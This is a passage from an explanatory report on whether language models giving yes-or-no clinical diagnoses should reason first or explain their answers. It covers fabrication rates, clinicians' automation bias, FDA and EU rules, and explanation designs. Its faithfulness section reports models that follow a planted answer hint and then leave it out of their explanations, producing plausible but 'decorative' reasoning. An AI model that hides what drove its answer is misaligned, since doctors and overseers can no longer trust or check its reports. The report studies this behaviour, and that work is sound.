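Suppose the woman's record mentions breathlessness, a fast pulse and a swollen calf, and the reasoning mentions breathlessness, the calf and an angiogram. The overlap is 2/4 and the coverage is 2/3. Inventing the angiogram lowers only the overlap, while omitting the pulse lowers both. Higher values of either measure were associated with better scores and a smaller loss from chain of thought. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

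#### Errors in the reasoning

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to check the reasoning for errors in three difficult tasks, one predicting death and two making a diagnosis. The errors were hallucinations (fabricated claims), omissions of important facts, and reasoning too incomplete to justify the answer.

| Error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
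| Fabricated claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omissions | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

At these rates, GPT-4o would write a fabricated claim in the reasoning for about 77 of the thousand patients, and Llama-3.3-70B for about 254. A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 and agreed with 97% of the fabrications that o3 had flagged. o3's flags were therefore usually right, but this check doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed. The expert also noticed that models sometimes treated an old illness as a current one, which is a risk with a record that says "history of pulmonary embolism".

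#### The study that favours reasoning

Kim, Jeong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after testing 11 models on the seven tasks of Med-HALT. They use "hallucination" for any misleading medical content. Three of the Med-HALT tasks test whether the model can judge a proposed answer, notice that none of the options is right, or recognize a nonsensical question, all of which require reasoning. The other four test whether it can recall the title or link of a journal article. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a review from 2023, reports that Med-HALT draws on medical exams from the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan.

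Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini-2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge.

The two headline percentages are almost identical but measure different things. The 86.3% is the share of models whose average score fell in one study, and the 86.4% is the share of comparisons in which hallucinations became rarer in the other. Neither measures how large the change was. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.1 points with its thinking mode off, but it counts as much towards the 86.3% as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which lost 8.7.

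### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the right option gets full credit however it words the rest of its answer. Wu and colleagues scored many of their tasks more strictly. A model got credit for extracting an event from a note only if it reproduced every detail, and they scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. Some models also often failed to give a usable answer after reasoning, since one analysis excluded models whose replies were valid less than 90% of the time. Constrained decoding would prevent unusable answers, so a yes-or-no system might lose less from reasoning than these averages suggest.

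The studies also used different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared reasoning against a prompt that forbade any explanation. The Med-HALT study used the question alone, so a model could have reasoned a little without being asked.

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 gained from chain of thought on Med-HALT and lost on the clinical texts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, July 2026) allows a broader comparison. It used a language model to retell 1,000 cases from the MedQA exam questions, each in a clinician's voice and in two first-person accounts, one full of worries about money and work, the other full of family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models then chose from four options, either giving only a letter or reasoning step by step first.

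Singh and colleagues averaged the results of 11 models, leaving out a medical model that often failed to follow instructions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 64.5% to 67.6% on the clinical versions and from 54.7% to 58.6% on the patients' accounts. Eight of the models improved significantly overall, and none became significantly worse.

Seven models appear in both this study and the one by Wu and colleagues. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when it reasoned before answering. The exam figures are averages over the three retellings.

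| Model | Clinical text tasks | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | −0.6 | +8.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | −0.9 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −5.9 | +3.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.5 | −1.8 |

Five of the seven models did worse on clinical texts and better on exam cases when they reasoned first, though the two columns use different scales, so the sizes of the changes are only loosely comparable. This suggests that the tasks and their scoring matter more than the choice of model. An exam case is short and nearly every fact in it is relevant, so the hard part is combining them. A hospital record is long and repetitive, and the hard part is often finding the right fact, which writing out steps may not help with.

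Yes-or-no questions about a clot fall somewhere between extraction tasks and exam cases. "Does the record mention a swollen calf?" is like an extraction task, so a developer has little reason to expect reasoning to help. "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" requires weighing several findings, as an exam case does, but the findings are scattered through a real record.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers change. On the patients' accounts, reasoning turned 17.4% of the right answers into wrong ones. The averages imply that a typical model lost about 95 right answers per 1,000 accounts and gained about 134. A hospital that switches to having its model reason first will therefore miss some clots that the old system would have found, even if it finds more in total.

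### Models trained to reason

Most of these comparisons test models that reason because the prompt tells them to. Developers have since trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought by default, and several Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Telling such a model to "give only the final answer" restricts its reply but doesn't prevent it from reasoning first. In Wu and colleagues' study, these models reasoned under both prompts, and the step-by-step prompt only made them reason again in the reply.

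The scores therefore let readers compare Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off when the prompt asks only for the final answer, a comparison the researchers did not discuss.

| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
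| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

Thinking mode raised the scores of all five models by 1.7 to 6.1 points. With thinking mode off, asking the same models to reason step by step lowered four of the five scores. The study therefore provides good evidence for letting a model reason before a restricted answer if its developers trained it to reason, even though it also has the strongest results against chain of thought.

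One likely reason is that this training rewards chains of thought that end in a right answer, whereas a model without it mostly imitates how people write explanations. The scores are averages over all 87 tasks, though, so they don't show how much thinking mode helps with yes-or-no diagnosis. Even the newest models in these studies are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

For a model trained to reason, the sensible default is to leave reasoning on and restrict only the final answer to yes or no. For other models, answering immediately takes less computation and is often at least as accurate on clinical records.

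### One word or a reasoned answer on clinic notes

Few researchers have compared the set-ups on a single clinical question with a short list of answers. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) did so in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, using 300 notes about patients with epilepsy. They asked Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, whether each patient had been seizure-free for the past 12 months. The model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

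| Prompt or model | Median accuracy | Time for 300 notes |
|---|---|---|
| One word only | 62% | 866 seconds |
| Reasons as well, "think step-by-step" | 50% | 3,574 seconds |
| Date of the note given in a separate message | 74% | 3,445 seconds |
| Smaller model trained on 700 labelled notes | 84% | 23 seconds |

Asking for reasons lowered the model's score by 12 percentage points and took four times as long. But neither version should be used, because the one-word answers were no better than always giving the most common label, and the reasoned answers were worse than that.

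The third prompt helps to explain the failure. It stated the date of the note in a separate message, followed by a prewritten reply in which the model acknowledged it, and accuracy rose to 74%. The question depends on the time between the last seizure and the visit, so reasoning step by step is of little use if the model loses track of the current date. This prompt also allowed replies of more than one word, so longer replies were not the only problem.

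It's also unclear whether the second prompt made the model reason before it answered. Ojemann and colleagues asked for a rationale in addition to the one-word response, so the model may sometimes have answered first and given its reasons afterwards.

### Explaining after the answer

Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, tested the effect of asking a model to explain its answer after giving it. They wrote out ten measurements for each participant, including movement scores, a smell test and results from brain scans, and asked four models whether the person had Parkinson's disease or was healthy. In one condition the models gave only the label, and in the other they followed it with exactly three sentences of explanation. The main test had 122 participants, and a second group consisted of 31 people who had joined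 the underlying research project later.

| Model | Errors in 122, label only | Errors in 122, with explanation | Errors in 31, label only | Errors in 31, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On the 31 later participants, three models made more errors with an explanation and GPT-4o made fewer. In a group that small, each participant accounts for 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, so a difference of one or two errors could easily be chance.

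The three-sentence explanations cannot have caused the differences, because each model wrote its label first. The prompts could have, since they differed in more than the request for an explanation. GPT-4o's prompt included no solved examples in the label-only condition and one pair in the explanation condition. The reverse was true for Claude, whose prompt also presented the measurements in a table in the label-only condition and in ordinary sentences in the other. Shin and colleagues had chosen the combination that scored best on the 122 participants in each condition. The study gives no good reason to think that explaining afterwards makes a diagnosis less accurate.

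Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards is the easiest set-up to add to an existing yes-or-no system. The developer can keep the original prompt, record the answer, and request the explanation in a separate step, so the answer can't change. But the explanation may contain fabricated claims and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Inventions in the intermediate text

In the second part of their study, Singh and colleagues tried a different kind of intermediate text, a short clinical case that each model wrote from the patient's account. Each model was told to add nothing and suggest no diagnosis. It then chose a lettered answer based on the rewritten case, without seeing the original account.

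In one case, a man with frontotemporal dementia said in the third retelling, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, apparently because they took his denial for a symptom. After his account was rewritten, eight of the 11 chose the right diagnosis. Across all the patients' accounts, rewriting raised accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, the same gain as step-by-step reasoning. On the clinical versions, where there was little to translate, rewriting lowered accuracy by about one point.

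The rewritten cases contained many fabricated claims despite the instructions. Of those based on patients' accounts, 34% included an age in years that the patient had not given, and half of these ages were wrong by at least eight years. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account appeared in 29% of the cases based on accounts about money and in 19% of those based on accounts about family and tradition.

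In a sample that an AI judge checked, each clinically relevant invented detail lowered the chance of a right answer by 1.0 percentage point, and the rewritten patient accounts contained two or three such details on average. Accuracy still rose because the clearer language helped more than the invented details hurt.

Systems that take many steps have more opportunities to fabricate information. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) examines OpenManus, which works through simulated cases in stages. In 214 cases, it produced 728 fabricated patient statements or test results. A second model blocked 532 of them, and the other 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 cases (69.6%). Restricting the final answer to yes or no would not have prevented these fabrications or their effect on the diagnosis.

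### Whether format rules harm reasoning

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a strict answer format harms a model's reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it does. They found that models scored lower on mathematical and logical puzzles when answering in formats such as JSON, which puts every piece of text in a named field, than when answering in free text. On classification tasks, including one about diagnosis, a strict format did little harm and sometimes helped.

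One of the paper's observations suggests a simpler cause for part of the loss. On one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The format had switched the model from reasoning first to explaining afterwards, so the reasoning could not help it reach the answer.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for the two conditions were not equivalent. Kurt repeated three of the tests on one of the original models with better-matched prompts, and the strict format did slightly better on all three. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but the criticism of the prompts was reasonable. Both sides tested models that are now very old.

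Singh and colleagues studied a related problem more recently. The models rewrote each account in prose and also converted it into a JSON form with fields for symptoms, medications, test results and so on, then answered from the form. All 11 models were less accurate with the form than with the prose, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The forms kept 72% to 80% of the facts in the original accounts, compared with 81% to 96% for the prose. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, so one with those fields might have lost less.

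A form for diagnosing pulmonary embolism could likewise have no field for travel and so leave out a long flight, which raises the risk of a clot. A developer who wants the model to reason first should let it do so in ordinary prose, put the answer field last, and apply the yes-or-no restriction only to that field.

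## What clinicians lose when no reasons are given

A hospital can let a model reason at length about a woman with a swollen calf, then discard the reasoning and show the doctor only its yes-or-no answer. Discarding the reasoning doesn't make the answer less accurate, but the doctor can't see how the model reached it.

### What a bare "yes" leaves out

If a model answers only "yes" when asked whether a patient has a blood clot, the doctor doesn't know which facts it used. It might have relied on the patient's swollen calf and pulse, or on a note about a clot in 2019. If the doctor knows that the calf has been swollen since a knee operation, an answer based on the swelling deserves less weight, but the doctor can't tell whether the model relied on it.

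A yes-or-no answer also doesn't include other possible diseases. If the model answers "no" when asked whether a breathless patient has a clot, the doctor gets no suggestion of pneumonia or heart failure. The doctor may also stop looking too early after a "yes", since the patient could have both a clot and pneumonia.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out urgency. Two patients with clots both get "yes", even if one can safely wait an hour for a scan and the other has falling blood pressure and may need treatment first. Showing the probability of a clot doesn't solve this, because a patient can have a 90% chance of a small clot or a 30% chance of a very dangerous one.

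Finally, a yes-or-no system has to work with the record as it is. It can't ask whether the woman has recently been on a long flight, or suggest a blood test before the scan. By contrast, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO starts with limited information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis (Maginative, *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*). King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much it gained from choosing its own questions. But a model that may only answer "yes" or "no" cannot do the task unless someone else chooses the questions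 and tests.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view AI-supported diagnosis, found that their scepticism often arose because the model did not show how it had gathered the evidence for its conclusion. However, giving doctors the reasons they want might not make them more accurate.

### A trial with 101 radiologists

The most direct evidence for giving reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

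The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice written in advance by an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One saw a single diagnosis, another saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's errors in the advice.

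| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | How often the advice was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the chain-of-thought group did clearly better than the group without advice. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the one that saw a list. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to which kind to use.

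The 7.2-point advantage is weaker evidence against yes-or-no answers than it seems. No group saw a one-word answer, because the "single diagnosis" came with 63 words on average, sometimes including a brief rationale. The advantage is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues allowed for the length of the texts and the time the radiologists took, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

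GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, so the chain-of-thought group received slightly more accurate advice as well as longer advice. That group was still ahead after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy. But when they compared only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the chain-of-thought group was right 94.0% of the time and the single-diagnosis group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, as Spitzer and colleagues point out.

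#### How often the radiologists followed wrong advice

The researchers also counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. For the list of five, they counted matches with the first diagnosis.

| Advice | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
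| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually followed the first one, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was listed second. A yes-or-no answer leaves out rival diagnoses, among other things, but adding only a list of them may do more harm than good.

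Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognize wrong advice. Their figures support this when chain of thought is compared with lists, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often as those in the single-diagnosis group. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right, which would be surprising if they were checking the reasoning closely. These rates come from very few cases, since GPT-4's chain of thought gave a wrong diagnosis in only four.

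GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. Radiologists who accepted every chain-of-thought diagnosis without reading the reasons would have scored 80% on these cases, higher than the group that read the reasons.

### When reasons make errors more convincing

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people on skin diseases, with several kinds of explanation. According to MIT's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, without reasons, and wrong predictions did not mislead them.

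Lay people reacted very differently. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The result for clinicians is the best evidence here for a yes-or-no system, because a prediction without an explanation is closer to a one-word answer than Spitzer and colleagues' 63 words are. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reasons help doctors, but they tested different specialties and models, so both could be right.

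Inexperienced doctors may be closer to lay people. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students who saw misleading explanations were also about as confident when wrong as when right. A hospital where junior doctors read the model's answers at night should probably give this trial more weight than the one with primary care physicians.

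#### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

References may make explanations safer because a doctor can look them up. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

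They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

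A source that seemed to support CORA made physicians much more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Trusting such sources was reasonable on average. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two found a supporting source and 65.8% when fewer did. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

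The sources may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians decided for themselves what counted as support, and someone who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly show or hide the sources.

#### Trials with deliberate errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

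The physicians with error-free advice put the right disease first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The 14.4-point difference is an average over all six cases, so if accuracy didn't change on the three cases with sound advice, it must have dropped by about 29 points on the three with flawed advice.

The trial shows that wrong advice misleads even trained doctors, but it did not compare advice with and without reasons, so the same errors might have done as much harm if given as single words. A label without reasons can also mislead. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. Doctors leaned towards the AI's classification even when the treatment results contradicted it.

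A simple warning seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from 2026, 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged three other language models' judgments. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly higher than the other half's. A hospital could show such a light beside a yes-or-no answer without giving reasons.

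Reasons can improve decisions on average and still do harm in the cases that matter most. In the table of 1,000 patients, the model wrongly answers "no" for two people with clots and "yes" for 98 people without one. Suppose a doctor who saw a bare "no" would have scanned those two anyway because they looked so ill, but a fluent paragraph about pneumonia persuades the doctor not to. If a missed clot is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the explanations have done as much harm as 18 false alarms. They would have to help doctors reject 18 of the 98 wrong "yes" answers to offset this harm.

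### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be correct and convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes that process and *plausible* if it only sounds right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) argues that testers should measure faithfulness separately from accuracy, because a model can answer correctly while citing facts that had no effect on its answer.

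*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of unfaithful medical explanations. It tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, then repeated the questions with an added hint, such as "The correct answer is option B". Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% of the questions right. When the hint was wrong, they chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases.

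In a hospital, the hint might be a line in a referral letter such as "I suspect a pulmonary embolism". A model could answer "yes" because of that line and then justify it with a paragraph about the patient's calf and pulse. The doctor on duty would mistake this for an independent second opinion, when the model had only repeated the suspicion in the letter.

#### Removing and changing the evidence

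Afolabi and colleagues also removed one reasoning step at a time and asked each model again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which suggests to them that the models often justified answers they had reached in some other way. But the figure would also be low if several facts supported the same answer. A model that answers "yes" because of the calf, the pulse and the breathlessness may still answer "yes" without the pulse, even though the pulse contributed to its original answer.

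Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when the researchers removed steps. They also report that the removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but that comparison is misleading. It compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and the models had far fewer wrong answers to begin with.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in the question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the change. They reversed a word such as "mild" or "acute", negated a symptom, or altered the patient's age or sex. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one example, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

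Across 11 open models, 72.9% of edits that introduced a new fact into a question changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the same answer was usually acceptable, since two clinicians who reviewed a sample of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying, because a doctor would expect it to mention the new fact. However, a model could take a fact into account without writing it down, and this test would not detect that.

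In another test, Xu, Gao and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and had 14 models continue from the damaged version. The typical change in accuracy was about zero. This suggests the models did not depend on the written steps, although they could still see the question and may have worked out the answer again.

The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They add that it may still accurately describe what did, and that it may still help a reader. Most of the models they tested were also small and are now old. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the field's clearest gap. It found no clinical study that compared a model's internal calculations with its written reasons, so all the evidence comes from changing the input and watching the output.

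#### What an unfaithful reason is still good for

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the doctor wants from the reasons, and some uses don't require a faithful explanation. The doctor can check a claim such as "the left calf is swollen" at the bedside, whether or not it influenced the model's answer. If the explanation mentions an angiogram that never took place, the doctor has a good reason to distrust the rest. An explanation can also remind the doctor of a fact that is easy to miss in the record.

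But to judge whether the model will be reliable for the next patient, a doctor needs to know what drives its answers, and the hint experiment shows that a sensible paragraph about the calf is poor evidence of that. Doctors who get only "yes" or "no" therefore lose claims they could check, but they lose much less insight into the model than they might suppose.

### What the law requires

US law gives developers an incentive to explain their software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces those rules, explained how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows developers what the agency is likely to treat as a device.

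To qualify for the exemption, software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and written reports.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

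A model that reads the woman's written record could meet the first two criteria, but a bare "yes" would fail the fourth.

The FDA's idea of a "basis" covers more than a paragraph of reasoning. The agency recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors can't tell which variables influenced its suggestions. A generated explanation might not solve that problem if, like most of those in the hint experiment, it leaves out what influenced the answer.

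Even giving good reasons would probably not exempt a system for diagnosing pulmonary embolism from regulation as a medical device. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA's examples of devices include software that searches a patient's information for a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. A program that answers "yes" to "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" is very similar. It also gives a specific diagnosis, which conflicts with the third criterion. A hospital could still use the program, but its developer would have to meet device requirements, which can include FDA review before sale.

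Giving reasons affects software's legal status more when the question is less urgent. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future heart disease from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure if doctors can review the basis for its predictions. If the same program predicted a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device.

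Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make "high-risk" systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms a person's health, safety or rights, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to listed uses, which include the triage of emergency patients but not medical diagnosis in general. Where it applies, the hospital owes the patient the explanation, and a doctor who saw only "no" would have to explain the decision without knowing why the model gave that answer.

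## Ways to give reasons alongside a fixed answer

A hospital can keep the yes-or-no answer and get the reasons separately. Four designs give the developer more control than asking the same model to explain its answer afterwards.

| Design | What it explains | What it can still fabricate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads on one model | Why the answer might be right, in free text | Any claim | Training on labelled cases with written explanations |
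| Removing one clause at a time | Which parts of the record changed the score | Nothing, because it writes no text | One extra run of the model per clause |
| Quoting the record or a guideline | Which passages support the answer | No wording, if software copies the passages, but the choice can mislead | More text for the doctor to read |
| A separate model that words the result | Which facts moved the score | Wrong effects and invented causes | A second model and a calculation of each fact's effect |

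### Two heads on one model

A classification head can give good probabilities, but training a model to classify can destroy its ability to write. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a head to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and trained the model for classification alone. Its written answers began to diverge from the head's answers as soon as training started. After the eleventh epoch (pass through the training data), the model had almost stopped producing readable text, and two epochs later it was printing nonsense such as "Pom Pom Pom".

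This happens because the loss depends only on the head's answer, so training doesn't penalize a change that ruins the text. The remedy is to add a second loss:

total loss = classification loss + writing loss

The classification loss is the usual one for training a head, and the writing loss applies the same measure to each token of a model explanation and the label that follows it. Suppose the two losses are 0.40 and 1.20, for a total of 1.60. A change that lowers the classification loss by 0.10 but raises the writing loss by 0.30 would be an improvement if only the classification loss counted, but it raises the total to 1.80.

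This method needs a written explanation for every training case. Yoon and colleagues had another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, write an explanation and a label up to five times per case. They kept the first attempt with the right label and dropped the case if no attempt had it. In one set of patients, this filter removed 138 of the 302 who died but only 101 of the 7,203 who survived, which lowered the share of deaths from 4.0% to 2.3%. A head trained on such data will tend to underestimate risk unless the hospital recalibrates it. The filter checks only the label, so an explanation that mentions an invented test can pass.

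The researchers tested the finished model on three yes-or-no tasks, none of which was diagnosis. Two were to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would die outside hospital, one within 30 days and the other within 90. The third was to judge whether the abstract of a medical paper supported a claim about a clinical trial. They compared the model with a small conventional neural network that detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring tokens and cannot generate text.

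| Task | AUROC, two heads | AUROC, small network | Replies in the required format | Readable text | Kappa, head against written label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.8586 | 0.8582 | 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.61 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.8574 | 0.8360 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 0.61 |
| Checking claims | 0.9457 | 0.8527 | 100% | 100% | 0.87 |

The second loss clearly preserved the model's ability to write. But the two-head model ranked patients by risk of death within 30 days no better than the small network did. Its only advantage on that task was that it also wrote text. Training it took about five days on four high-end graphics cards.

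The kappa of 0.61 is a practical problem because a doctor would sometimes see an answer and an explanation that contradict each other. If the head and the text each gave a "yes" for 20 of the thousand patients, they would both give a "yes" for only about 12 of them. They would contradict each other for about 16 patients, 8 in each direction.

Changing the threshold could make this worse. At a threshold of 0.5, the head found only 14% of the deaths within 30 days, so a hospital would probably want a much lower one. It can change the head's threshold, but the written label has none. With the threshold of 0.10 from the earlier example, the head would answer "yes" for the woman with the swollen calf, whose corrected probability is 0.14, while the model might well write that she has no clot. The developer could put the head's answer into the prompt before the model writes. The text would then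 nearly always match the head's answer, but the model would be writing reasons for an answer it had been given.

Yoon and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the explanations were readable and matched their labels. They did not check the explanations against the discharge notes, so the rate of fabricated claims is unknown.

### Removing one clause at a time

A program can also find out what a model relied on without asking it to write anything. It deletes one clause from the input, runs the model again and records the change:

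effect of a clause = P(disease | full text) − P(disease | text without the clause)

Ahmed did this with Clef-Flash, the model that chooses among 24 diseases, using four short patient descriptions written for the purpose. The table shows some of the results for three of the descriptions.

| True disease | Clause removed | Probability before | Probability after | Model's new first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
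| Psoriasis | "dry silvery scales peeling off" | Over 99.99% | 0.12% | Impetigo (99.59%) |
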